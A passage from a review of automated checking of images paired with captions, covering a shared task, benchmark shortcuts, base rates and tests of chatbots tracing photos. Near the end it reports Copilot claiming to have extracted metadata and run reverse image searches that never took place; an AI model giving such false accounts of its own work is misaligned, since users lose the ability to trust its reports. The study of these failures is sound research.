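Some verdicts depend on combining several facts. One claim used a photo that supposedly showed Kamala Harris with her parents. The evidence dated the photo to 2016, but her mother had died in 2009, so the caption could be rejected without finding a page that debunked it.

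*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used this dataset. Systems had to label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or resting on conflicting or selective evidence, and submit the evidence they found. A correct verdict counted only if the system had found enough of the annotators' evidence, with a threshold of 0.3. Finding one piece out of three was enough (0.33), but one out of four was not (0.25). Without this rule, a system that labelled every claim "refuted" would have scored 78% on the 352 test claims.

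The table shows three of the six teams that entered the final round, along with the organisers' baseline. The last three columns break the score down by the correct verdict.

| System | Annotators' evidence found | Overall score | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 54% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| ADA-AGGR | 46% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| AIC CTU | 33% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
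| Baseline | 17% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants a checker to abstain when it lacks enough evidence. The winning team, HUMANE, got no credit on any of these claims, while the baseline, which was much weaker overall, did best. There were only about 21 such claims, and a system could also lose credit by missing the annotators' evidence. Still, every system scored below 0.2, so the problem wasn't limited to one design.

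The overall scores are also approximate because they rely on an AI model to judge whether each system's evidence matched the annotators'. The model's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. The correlation was only 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence, apparently because the team submitted only text and the reference answers sometimes included images. Human ratings still largely agreed with the order of the teams.

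### Posts with several images

A real post can have a long text and several pictures from different events. *ReMMD* (2026) introduces ReMMDBench, a benchmark of 500 real-world samples with 2,756 images, or about 5.5 per sample, compared with an average of 1.4 per claim in AVerImaTeC's test set. The samples cover five languages and two mixed-language settings, and their texts fall into three length ranges. Each sample has one of five truth labels, labels for eight kinds of distortion, the sources of the evidence and a written rationale.

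The accompanying checker, ReMMD-Agent, splits a post into small claims and records which image goes with each one. It stores the evidence it finds so that it can reuse a page for another claim. If a post had six images and five claims, searching separately for every combination would take 30 searches, while searching once for each image and each claim would take 11.

ReMMD-Agent, using GPT-5.2 as its model, chose the correct truth label for 41.8% of the samples and had a macro-F1 of 39.1%. It did better than the other systems tested but still mislabeled most samples. Random guessing among the five labels would be right 20% of the time.

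ReMMD-Agent cost 17.5% less to run than MMD-Agent, which checks the text, the image and the match between them in sequence, and 79.9% less than T2-Agent, which explores many possible sequences of searches. T2-Agent was the most expensive in this test but not the most accurate.

### One model or several agents

An *agent* in these systems is a model with its own instructions and often its own tools. Several agents may share one underlying model. The simplest alternative is to give a model all the evidence in a single call. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a system that does this, using one reverse image search per image and one model call per claim. The system took third place and is cheap to run.

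*VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and Park, 2026) describes the winning system, in which separate agents handle the text evidence, the visual evidence and the relation between them. The system turns the agents' reports into questions and answers, and a final agent then gives the verdict. This design scored 0.55, against 0.35 for the single call. However, the teams used different models, and the winning team, HUMANE, found far more of the annotators' evidence. Better retrieval could explain much of the gap.

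Yan and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their tests, in which the multi-agent systems MMD-Agent and LRQ-FACT averaged only 56% and 67%. They suggest that separate modules reached conflicting conclusions. But they compared these systems with a model they had trained for the task, so training may matter more than the number of agents.

Having several models vote helps only if they make different mistakes. The checker in *RAMA* (2025) has three models judge the same image, caption and web evidence, then takes the majority verdict. If each model were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. But if the search returns a page about a different flood from the one pictured, all three models read it and may agree on the same wrong verdict.

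Agents can also choose which search to try next. The checker that Sagar and colleagues tested with and without forensic detectors explores different sequences of tools. Half of its quality score for each sequence comes from a model's rating of how coherent the steps are, and the other half is the average of three numbers that measure length, variety of tools and lack of immediate repetition. By this formula, one search gets 0.76, four steps with four different tools get 0.96, and four steps with one tool used twice in a row get 0.77. Penalising repetition stops the checker from repeating steps without making progress, but it could also discourage a sensible second query with better keywords.

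Each extra step in a checker needs to be tested separately. When the ADA-AGGR team removed the stage in which a model answered questions about the evidence, processing became much faster and accuracy hardly changed. None of the AVerImaTeC teams ran a controlled comparison between asking all the questions at once and asking them one at a time, with each depending on earlier answers.

### Live search or a fixed archive

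A checker that handles new posts needs live search, because a fixed archive won't contain the latest news. For research, live search is expensive and hard to repeat, because results change from week to week. The AVerImaTeC organisers therefore supplied a fixed archive with about 786,000 web addresses for the 352 test claims. It included the annotators' sources, along with pages about similar but different events to make the task harder.

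This archive makes comparisons fairer, but the organisers made it easier than the open web by making sure it covered the evidence behind each verdict. It was also incomplete, because their software extracted usable text from only 64% of the addresses on the main list, and some of that text was just menus and cookie notices. HUMANE collected the pages again with better software and gained 24% more text about the claims and 16% more about the images. AIC CTU added Google Lens as another image search. Cao and colleagues conclude that using several image search engines is crucial.

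Xu and colleagues propose testing each model in three ways: with the post alone, with a fixed set of evidence, and with live search. A model that succeeds with the fixed evidence but fails with live search has a retrieval problem. If a model fails even with the right evidence, better search won't fix the failure. Their benchmark has 1,520 posts in its main set. Models gave more accurate verdicts and better-grounded explanations when given the evidence.

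*M4FC* (2025) divides the work further into six separate tasks, such as extracting the claim, verifying the location and predicting the verdict, which developers can use to find the step that fails. Its 6,980 claims come from 22 fact-checking organisations.

### Keeping the published answer out of the test

Most real test claims come from fact-checks, so a checker with web access may find the article that supplied the correct answer, a problem researchers call *leakage*. If the checker finds a page headed "No, this photo doesn't show Harrow", it will get the verdict right without tracing the photo. That would serve a user who wants a quick answer very well, but we would learn little about how the checker would handle a post that nobody has examined yet.

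The AVerImaTeC organisers excluded fact-checking sites and set a date limit so that the evidence would predate each claim. The date limit is needed because a newspaper may report the fact-checkers' finding the next day, and the exclusion is needed because a fact-checker may have examined the same photo years earlier. Even with both, the search can return a page that was updated after the claim but still carries its old date.

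Fact-checkers often stamp "FALSE" across a picture before publishing it, so the image can reveal the answer. Xu and colleagues removed such images using an AI model and manual checks.

Pairs made from news articles have the reverse problem, since a search may find the original article only for the true pairs. A checker could then learn that an exact match means "true" without comparing any facts. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed exact matches from the same website, their network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on this shortcut, though copies on other websites could remain.

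Filtering can't remove what a model learned in training. Cao and colleagues compared scores on claims from before and after January 2025, the training cutoff of HUMANE's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. HUMANE scored 0.53 on the 330 older claims and 0.73 on the 22 newer ones, and most other teams also did better on the newer ones. This is some evidence that memorisation isn't the main source of their success. But 22 claims is a small sample, and evidence about recent events may be easier to find.

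### How search errors reach the verdict

A checker's accuracy depends on every earlier step. In the tracing experiments, one Google search found a usable page for about 66% of images with earlier copies online, and a language model judged about 96% of captions correctly when it had the true context. Suppose a checker has these rates and, when the search fails, guesses with a 50% chance of being right. Its accuracy would be 0.66 × 0.96 + 0.34 × 0.5, or about 80%. A perfect language model would raise this only to 83%, while a search that succeeded 90% of the time would raise it to 91%.

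If the checker abstained instead of guessing, it would answer 66% of the cases and get 96% of those right. That would be more useful to a fact-checker, who would know which third of the posts still needed checking.

A search can also return the wrong page. A report about a different flood may look relevant, and a language model can write a fluent explanation based on it. The error is hard to notice later if the checker keeps only a summary. If the checker also saved a link, date and quotation for each statement, a person could see that the page is about another town.

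Retrieved evidence can also change what the model reports seeing. Suppose a shop sign in the flood photo is too blurred to read, and a web page says the flood hit Harrow High Street. The model may then report that the sign reads "Harrow". This looks like independent confirmation of the page's claim, but the word came from the page. *WorldFact-Bench* guards against this by storing the visual observation separately from the retrieved evidence.

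AgentFact gets some of its evidence from DIRE, a forensic detector. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, DIRE caught only 1.4% of generated images that had been scanned or re-photographed. If the final model treats a "real" result from DIRE as proof that an image is authentic, it will repeat DIRE's mistakes in its verdict.

### AI-made variation and polluted evidence

These systems mostly assume that an old photo will still look much the same and that web pages about it will be truthful. In *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when AI tools weaken both assumptions. They built a benchmark of 16,000 news items from 4,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs, using AI to vary the images, the text or both. They tested six VLM-based detectors, including three general-purpose models and three specialised systems, one of which was SNIFFER.

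In the main comparison, which used AI-made variations of the images, F1 fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points, depending on the detector. Rewording the text had little effect. Changing an image can mislead the model about what the image shows and can also stop a search from finding the original.

Most of the drop in accuracy was on real news. On average, the detectors recognised 89% of the real items before the change and 64% afterwards. Part of this drop depends on what counts as "real". The researchers kept that label if an AI-made image preserved the meaning of the original, and human reviewers confirmed that it nearly always did. But a generated picture presented as a news photo is false evidence even if the event happened, so flagging it might be reasonable even though the benchmark scored that as an error.

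Li and colleagues also added misleading AI-written material to the evidence. Accuracy fell by a further 3 to 27 points, and three of the six detectors ended below 50%, worse than guessing. They report that the specialised systems were generally more stable. Of the six detectors, SNIFFER lost the least accuracy, but LEMMA, also a specialised system, lost the most, so having its own retrieval strategy doesn't necessarily make a detector safer. All six rely on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

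A checker should give more weight to sources with a known record and to pages that demonstrably existed before the post. Counting how many pages agree is unreliable because AI makes extra pages easy to create. For the flood photo, one archived newspaper page from eleven years ago is better evidence than 20 unfamiliar sites that appeared this morning and repeat the caption. If the checker can find only those 20 sites, it should abstain from judging the photo.

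## Measuring whether a checker works

A checker can score well on a benchmark without tracing an image or comparing it with its caption. If most of the false examples contain AI-generated pictures, a program that only detects such pictures will do well. Before trusting a score, a reader needs to know how a much simpler program would score on the same test.

### When half of the pair is enough

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) compared similar models trained on images alone, on text alone and on both. On VMU-Twitter, a widely used set of tweets with pictures, the image-only model was 83.7% accurate, while the best model given both images and text was 80.5% accurate. The test set has 1,090 tweets but only 104 images, many of them edited. One model given both produced the same verdict for an image paired with three different tweets, so it apparently wasn't using the text.

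Some earlier systems had also used the VMU-Twitter test set to choose their settings, which tends to inflate scores. When Papadopoulos and colleagues used separate data to choose settings, both of their models scored lower, but the image-only model still outperformed the other (81.0% to 77.3%).

COSMOS, the benchmark of images with two captions each, had the opposite problem: a text-only model scored 72.6%, while the best model using both image and text scored 66.9%. The wording of the captions can be enough to reveal the answer. In a sample of 200 pairs, Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that 48% were false claims in which the picture or the caption added little. One was a claim about dead people voting, illustrated with a loosely related image.

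Their own benchmark, VERITE, leaves out such cases and reuses the same images and captions under different labels. The table shows how this works for one fact-checked photo.

| Image | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed railway bridge in Russia | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | True |
| The same Russian bridge | The bridge collapsed in 2022 during the war in Ukraine | Miscaptioned |
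| Collapsed bridge in Chile | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | Out of context |

The first and second rows share the image of the Russian bridge, and the first and third share the Murmansk caption, so a model needs both the image and the caption to distinguish all three rows. VERITE has 338 true, 338 miscaptioned and 324 out-of-context pairs.

This balancing limits models that use only the text or only the image, but they can still do better than guessing because each false caption appears only once. A text-only model that recognised every false caption and called everything else true would be right on 676 of the 1,000 pairs. The best text-only model scored 43.7% and the best image-only model 37.5%, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels. The best model with both inputs scored 52.1%, so combining them helped, but it recognised only a third of the miscaptioned pairs.

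The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only true and miscaptioned pairs, where no caption repeats. The best text-only model then scored 64.8%, and the best model using both the image and the text scored 64.5%.

People can also look for one-sided examples directly. In *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025), Lin, Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge 300 pairs from each of two benchmarks. The annotators thought the image dominated in 13% of the MMFakeBench pairs and the text in another 13%. For Fakeddit, the figures were 15% and 10%. Using a different definition and a rough check, Papadopoulos and colleagues had estimated that falsehood came mainly from one side in about 45% of Fakeddit pairs. The annotators' figures may understate the problem for software, since a model can use traces of an image generator that no annotator would notice.

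### Early, mid and late fusion

In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (September 2026), Sharma and Patil tried to establish which parts of a checker's design matter most. They combined five image models, five text models, three ways of joining the two and three final classifiers, which gave 225 designs. They trained each design separately on MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench, then tested each of the 675 resulting checkers normally, without the image, without the text and on each of the two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. This made 3,375 experiments in total.

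*Fusion* is the step that joins information from the image and the text. Let *v* be the image embedding and *t* the text embedding. Separate classifiers can turn these into scores *s*ᵥ and *s*ₜ, and the scores into probabilities *p*ᵥ and *p*ₜ. The final classifier then receives one of three lists, where the semicolon means that one list follows the other:

- early fusion: *z* = [*v*; *t*]
- mid fusion: *z* = [*s*ᵥ; *s*ₜ]
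- late fusion: *z* = [*p*ᵥ; *p*ₜ]

Early fusion keeps all the numbers in both embeddings, usually hundreds in each. With two possible labels, mid and late fusion keep only two numbers from each side. The table gives average *macro-precision*, which is precision averaged over the labels.

| Fusion | MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75.2% | 88.8% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
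| Mid | 72.2% | 88.2% | 62.3% | 74.2% |
| Late | 72.1% | 88.0% | 62.2% | 74.1% |

Early fusion was best on average for all three benchmarks, though it was better in only 60% of the individual comparisons. The choice of image model made a larger difference, with about 7.5 points between the best and the worst.

One of the final classifiers, logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs. With early fusion, its score is *a* · *v* + *b* · *t* + *c*, where *v* depends only on the image, *t* depends only on the text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are learned in training. Changing the caption therefore moves the score by the same amount whatever the picture shows, so this model can't check whether the two match. It can't do this with mid or late fusion either, because the image and text still contribute separately.

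Logistic regression averaged 76.4% macro-precision, about the same as XGBoost's 76.3%, even though only XGBoost can learn how inputs interact. XGBoost may have been poor at learning to match embeddings. But logistic regression reached 91.7% on MiRAGeNews, so a checker can do very well there without comparing a caption with its picture.

### Why the models relied on images

Removing the image cost the models an average of 13.4 points of macro-precision, while removing the text cost 4.8.

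| Benchmark | Loss without the image | Loss without the text |
|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 9.6 points | 6.6 points |
| MiRAGeNews | 21.7 points | 6.5 points |
| VLDBench | 9.0 points | 1.4 points |

Sharma and Patil conclude that gains from combining image and text usually come from visual evidence that is hard to replace. That is true of these models on these benchmarks, but much of the result comes from how researchers built the benchmarks.

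*MiRAGeNews* is the clearest case of a benchmark that a checker can solve just by detecting generated images. Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) took captioned photos from *The New York Times*, had GPT-4 write a misleading version of each caption, and had the image generator Midjourney illustrate the new captions. In every pair, the image and caption are either both real or both AI-made. The benchmark therefore contains no genuine photos with false captions, the most common problem fact-checkers record.

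Huang and colleagues' image detector correctly classified 98.0% of image-caption pairs from the sources it was trained on. Adding a text detector raised this only to 98.4%. The text detector helped more on pairs from news outlets and image generators that were not in the training data, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 83.7%. The combined system averaged the two detectors' outputs without comparing the caption with the picture.

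MMFakeBench has a similar shortcut because its false pairs include AI-generated images, while its real pairs come from collections of photographs. On VLDBench, Sharma and Patil put the text at a disadvantage by cutting each one to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, a small fraction of a typical article. A model given only the start of an article has little chance of finding a false claim further down.

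The size of the losses also depends on how the researchers removed each input. They trained the models on both inputs and withheld one only during the test, which is harder than training a model on text alone. With logistic regression on MiRAGeNews, removing images lowered the score by 13.1 points under mid fusion and 43.6 under late fusion. The loss in AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was about the same for both (9.7 and 9.2 points), so much of the larger drop came from a badly placed cut-off. On average, removing images still lowered AUC more than removing text did (12.1 points compared with 3.9).

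The transfer tests are a better check for shortcuts, because a clue found only in one benchmark should fail on another. The table gives average macro-precision, with results on the training benchmark in italics.

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | *73.2%* | 63.3% | 54.5% |
| MiRAGeNews | 62.6% | *88.3%* | 49.3% |
| VLDBench | 52.6% | 52.0% | *62.8%* |

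Models trained on MiRAGeNews did no better than chance on VLDBench, with an AUC of 48.9%. Transfer worked best between MiRAGeNews and MMFakeBench, which both contain many generated images. A model can learn something useful and still score poorly on another benchmark. For example, a good detector of generated pictures should struggle on VLDBench, whose labels mostly concern the content and tone of real news articles. Someone who trains a checker on one of these benchmarks can't expect its score to hold for a different kind of falsehood.

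### What VLDBench's scores support

*VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding images improves detection. In its main example, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 74.8% with text and images, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 70.3% with text alone. The model with images has about eleven times as many parameters, so the 4.5-point gap can't be attributed to the images. In the paper's own scaling test, the 26-billion-parameter version of another model scored 5 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. Size doesn't always help on this benchmark, though, since a text-only Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 68.2%, below the 1B model.

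Comparisons between models of similar size give mixed results.

| Text-only model | Accuracy | Related model with images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 55.2% | LLaVA-v1.5-Vicuna-7B | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6% | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.9% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3% |

The paper's summary describes gains of 25 to 30 points for smaller model families, but the gain for its example, the Vicuna pair, is 17 points. Vicuna also started below 57.1%, the score a model would get by calling every article likely disinformation. The models that were given images had received extra training as well, which may have made them better at following the prompt. A fairer test would give one model the same articles with and without their images. *MERIT* (2025) describes a similar comparison, which keeps the underlying model fixed but tests whether a new checker design helps.

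The robustness tests have more serious problems. Raza and colleagues blurred images, added noise or resized them, and measured the fall in F1. They report falls of 1.8 to 3.2 points for seven text-only models, although according to their settings these models received only the article text. Changing an image can't affect a model that never receives it, and the falls are much larger than the random variation between runs. The row for the text-only model InternLM2 is also identical to the row for InternVL2, which does take images, so at least one is probably a copying error.

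The paper also reports that the 11-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell by 22.4 points when both text and image changed. It measures the fall from a starting score of 75.9%, which it assigns to the 1-billion-parameter model. That may be a labeling error, since the larger model's F1 after fine-tuning was also 75.9%, but it leaves the size of the fall uncertain.

Some of the changes could also alter the correct answer. Blurring a news photo normally leaves an article as accurate as before, but swapping in a contradictory photo from another article may make it misleading. Suppose an accurate report says that the Harrow dam reopened on Monday, and the test replaces its photo with one of a broken dam. A checker that now answers "likely disinformation" may have correctly detected the contradiction, but scoring it against the original label would count this as an error. Adding "not" to a true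 sentence creates the same problem. Testers therefore need to relabel the changed pairs before counting a different answer as a failure.

Raza and colleagues also tested the two Llama models on 1,000 Fakeddit posts, without further training. The model given images was right on 71.4% and the text-only model on 66.2%, both lower than on VLDBench. Because the models differ in size, the comparison again doesn't clearly show whether images helped. The test also counted every post labelled "fake" as disinformation, though Papadopoulos and colleagues estimated that about 40% of Fakeddit is memes, visual jokes and similar material.

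One of the reported Fakeddit scores doesn't fit the others. The paper describes a set with equal numbers of real and fake posts. On such a set, a model with 71.4% accuracy must have a macro-F1 of at least about 69%, even if all its mistakes are of one kind, but the paper reports 66.8%. Either the two groups weren't equal or the figure is a different kind of F1.

### Benchmarks that separate kinds of falsehood

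MMFakeBench at least shows where a checker goes wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, assembled 11,000 pairs, of which 30% are real. The rest have three sources of falsehood:

- False text (30%). Rumours from fact-checking sites, altered Wikipedia sentences or ChatGPT appear with a picture that seems to support them. The picture may be a real photo or AI-generated.
- False images (10%). The text is true, but an editor or an image generator has put something false in the picture, such as the Queen's face in the Thames.
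- Mismatches (30%). These include pairs from NewsCLIPpings, along with small edits that make the image and caption disagree.

A checker has to label each image-caption pair as real or as having one of these three faults. OpenAI's GPT-4V got a macro-F1 of 48.8% when asked directly and 61.5% when it checked the text, the image and the match between them in turn. Eighty people who each judged 50 pairs chose the right category 37.9% of the time.

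If the only question is whether a pair is false, a program that always answered "false" would be 70% accurate. In the same benchmark's four-way test, a program that always answered "real" would be 30% accurate. A score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of labels and the share of pairs with each label.

Even the four categories treat a trivial edit and a dangerous one alike. Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *T-IMPACT*, try to grade how much a change affects the story. Their benchmark has 98,786 news-style pairs, about 90% of them manipulated. In one example, adding glasses to a construction worker counts as low severity, changing his face as medium and removing him as high. Software first calculates

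*S* = 0.35*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*C* + 0.15*A* + 0.05(1 − *V*)

where *T* is the importance of the changed object, *I* is how out of place the change is, *C* is how far it contradicts the rest of the pair, *A* is how much it stands out and *V* is how visible the changed area is. The researchers chose the weights themselves, then adjusted the scores using ratings from three people.

The idea is useful, but the grades aren't yet reliable. All three raters chose the same severity level for only 17% of the 500 manipulated pairs. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.12 with human judgment, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One rater's correlation with the average of the other two was 0.43.

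Singh and colleagues also recorded the direction of each error, which an average can hide. The VLM LLaVA had the smallest average error of the models tested, but rated 99% of the pairs as less severe than their labels indicated. A newsroom that used such a model to decide what to check first would get almost no warning about the worst cases.

### Scores for newer models

A search for recent papers found no MMFakeBench scores for the current frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-4V's result is from 2024. The best later score found on the same four-way test is 61.7%, from a specially trained model in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025). The VLDBench and T-IMPACT papers tested only models that anyone can download.

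The closest recent evidence concerns AI-generated video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 labelled more than 99% of real clips as real but detected only 2.9% to 4.4% of fakes, depending on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected more than half of the fakes, with a macro-F1 of about 63%. GPT-4o had earlier shown the same bias as GPT-5.5 toward answering "real" on MiRAGeNews, where it accepted every real pair from the dataset's main source but detected only 3.6% of the fakes made with Midjourney.

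These results don't reveal how well a current model would judge an image with its caption, particularly if it could search the web.

### How the base rate changes the value of a flag

Benchmarks probably contain a far higher share of misleading image-caption pairs than most real feeds do. The share is 57% in VLDBench, 70% in MMFakeBench and about 90% in T-IMPACT.

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pairs, of which 2% mislead, so 200 are misleading and 9,800 are honest. The checker has 90% *sensitivity*, another name for recall, and 90% *specificity*, the share of honest pairs that it passes. It flags 180 misleading pairs and misses 20. It also flags 980 honest pairs. Of its 1,160 flags, only 180 are right, or about 16%.

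In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to the same checker at different base rates.

| Misleading pairs | Correct flags per 10,000 | Wrong flags per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6,300 | 300 | 95% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |

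The checker is 90% accurate in every row. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure at a base rate of 2%, because a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. For half of its flags to be right at that base rate, the checker would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 1.8% without missing more misleading pairs.

A flag can still be useful at nearly 16% precision, because only 2% of all pairs mislead and the checker leaves just 20 misleading pairs among the 8,840 it doesn't flag. If each review takes five minutes, a person can find the other 180 by checking every flagged pair in about 97 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 pairs would take more than 800. Automatically removing every flagged pair, though, would mostly remove honest posts.

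The 2% base rate is an assumption, and a platform has to estimate its own by checking a random sample of posts. The rate will be much higher among posts that users have reported, so the same checker will have better precision there. Its recall and false positive rate may also change, since reported posts can be harder to judge.

### A short test protocol

Before using a checker on real posts, a team can test it in five steps.

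1. Split the data by date. Choose the model's settings on older pairs and test it on pairs that appeared after its training data ended. Keep every copy of an image, and preferably every post about an event, on the same side of the split. If the checker searches the web, block later pages that could reveal the answer.

2. Use real cases from the places where the checker will work. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the false positive rate, but at a base rate of 2%, 1,000 posts would include only about 20 misleading ones. If the checker caught 18 of those, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A separate set of confirmed misleading pairs gives a steadier estimate.

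3. Run single-modality baselines. Train one version on the text alone and another on the image alone, keeping the model's size and training as similar as possible. Include a program that always gives the most common label. If the full checker barely beats these, its score is no evidence that it compares the image with the caption.

4. Let the checker abstain, and count how often it does so for misleading and honest pairs separately. In the example above, a checker that abstained on all 200 misleading pairs and passed the other 9,800 would answer 98% of the time and never be wrong, but it would catch nothing. The test should also include pairs for which no adequate evidence exists, where abstaining is the right answer.

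5. Put a cost on each kind of error before choosing a cut-off. If a false flag costs 1 unit and a missed pair costs *c*, the checker in the example costs 980 + 20*c*, while flagging nothing costs 200*c*. The checker is worth using only if *c* is above about 5.4. That may be easy to justify when a false flag wastes five minutes of a reviewer's time, and much harder when it removes an accurate report of a flood while people are deciding whether to leave their homes.

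## Relying on chatbots and automated checks for real posts

Most people who doubt a post have no purpose-built checker, so they ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or tag Grok, the chatbot built into X, in a reply. *Fact-check?* (2026) counts 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool available on X, between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

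On posts in general, Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers nearly as often as they agree with each other. In one study that *Fact-check?* reviews, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), report a wider gap on 100 posts, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among fact-checkers. Neither study's figures are specific to posts that depend on a picture, and chatbots have made many more serious mistakes with those.

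### Asking chatbots where a photo came from

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ten photographs by agency photojournalists to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, plus Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked them to say whether each photo was real and to identify its place, date and source. Columbia Journalism Review published the results. News outlets had published all the photos widely, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

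Across 280 queries, only 14 answers (5%) gave the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, succeeding just over a quarter of the time. If each model received 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six models together gave about three.

This standard was stricter than most fact-checks need. An answer with the right town and day but no photographer would still expose a recycled photo. The models were best at identifying places, then dates, then photographers. The 5% figure therefore understates how often an answer contained something useful, though a user would have had trouble telling which part was right.

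The chatbots failed mainly because most of them wrote a description of the picture and searched the web for that, instead of running a reverse image search. A description leaves out the details that make a photo unique, such as the exact position of each car in a flooded street, so it can fit photos of unrelated events. One version of ChatGPT mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one hit by shelling in Ukraine, because the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit both.

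Perplexity got only one of the ten photos right, a picture of the floods in Valencia, Spain, that Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. It worked from clues in the photo, including a number plate with a blue European Union band, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, then searched for matching floods until it found the right place, date and photographer. Google's reverse image search instead found news articles containing the same picture, many of which credited Saiz.

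Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, and concluded that the photo showed floods in Venice because the other clues suggested Europe. RTÉ reported that Grok made a similar mistake with a real video from Tehran during the 2026 war on Iran. It placed the scene in Italy because it wrongly identified Italian flags, which have the same three colours as Iran's.

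Every model in the Tow Center's test also labeled at least one of the real photos AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did this with six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza that had appeared in the press. Its stated reasons were that it had found no copy at a news outlet or photo agency, and that the press would have published such a striking picture.

Some answers described checks that never took place, so a list of methods in a chatbot's answer is not evidence that it used them. For a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot reported that it had extracted the camera's metadata, although the file was a screenshot and had none. It also listed searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, and concluded that John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

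These models are now more than a year old. GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave working links to pages with the photo, so better tools could fix much of the problem. For now, users can run the image search themselves and give the chatbot the pages they find.

### Claims that nobody has debunked yet

In February 2026, Full Fact began a test closer to everyday use. Its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again after the article appeared. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted as real a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. Grok also accepted an AI-generated image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020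 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

Full Fact's account doesn't give the total number of queries, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The 39 are entries in a published list, 33 from before the articles appeared and six from afterwards, and many entries cover wrong answers from several models. Counted by model, the first 33 entries contain about 60 wrong answers, including 23 from Grok and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the reporters had asked five models about 50 claims, 60 wrong answers would be an error rate of 24%, but if they had asked about 200 claims, it would be 6%.

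OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its *API*, the connection through which other software reaches a model, and so hadn't tested ChatGPT as most people use it. It also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that can't open a link may answer from the question alone. That might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro described an image of a supposed political rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. But people do paste links into chatbots, and a chatbot shouldn't give a verdict on an image it couldn't open.

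Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel. However, Full Fact's trial also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's newest generation at the time. Google said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But it ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were probably already online, so the result may mainly show that Gemini can find a published answer. X didn't respond.

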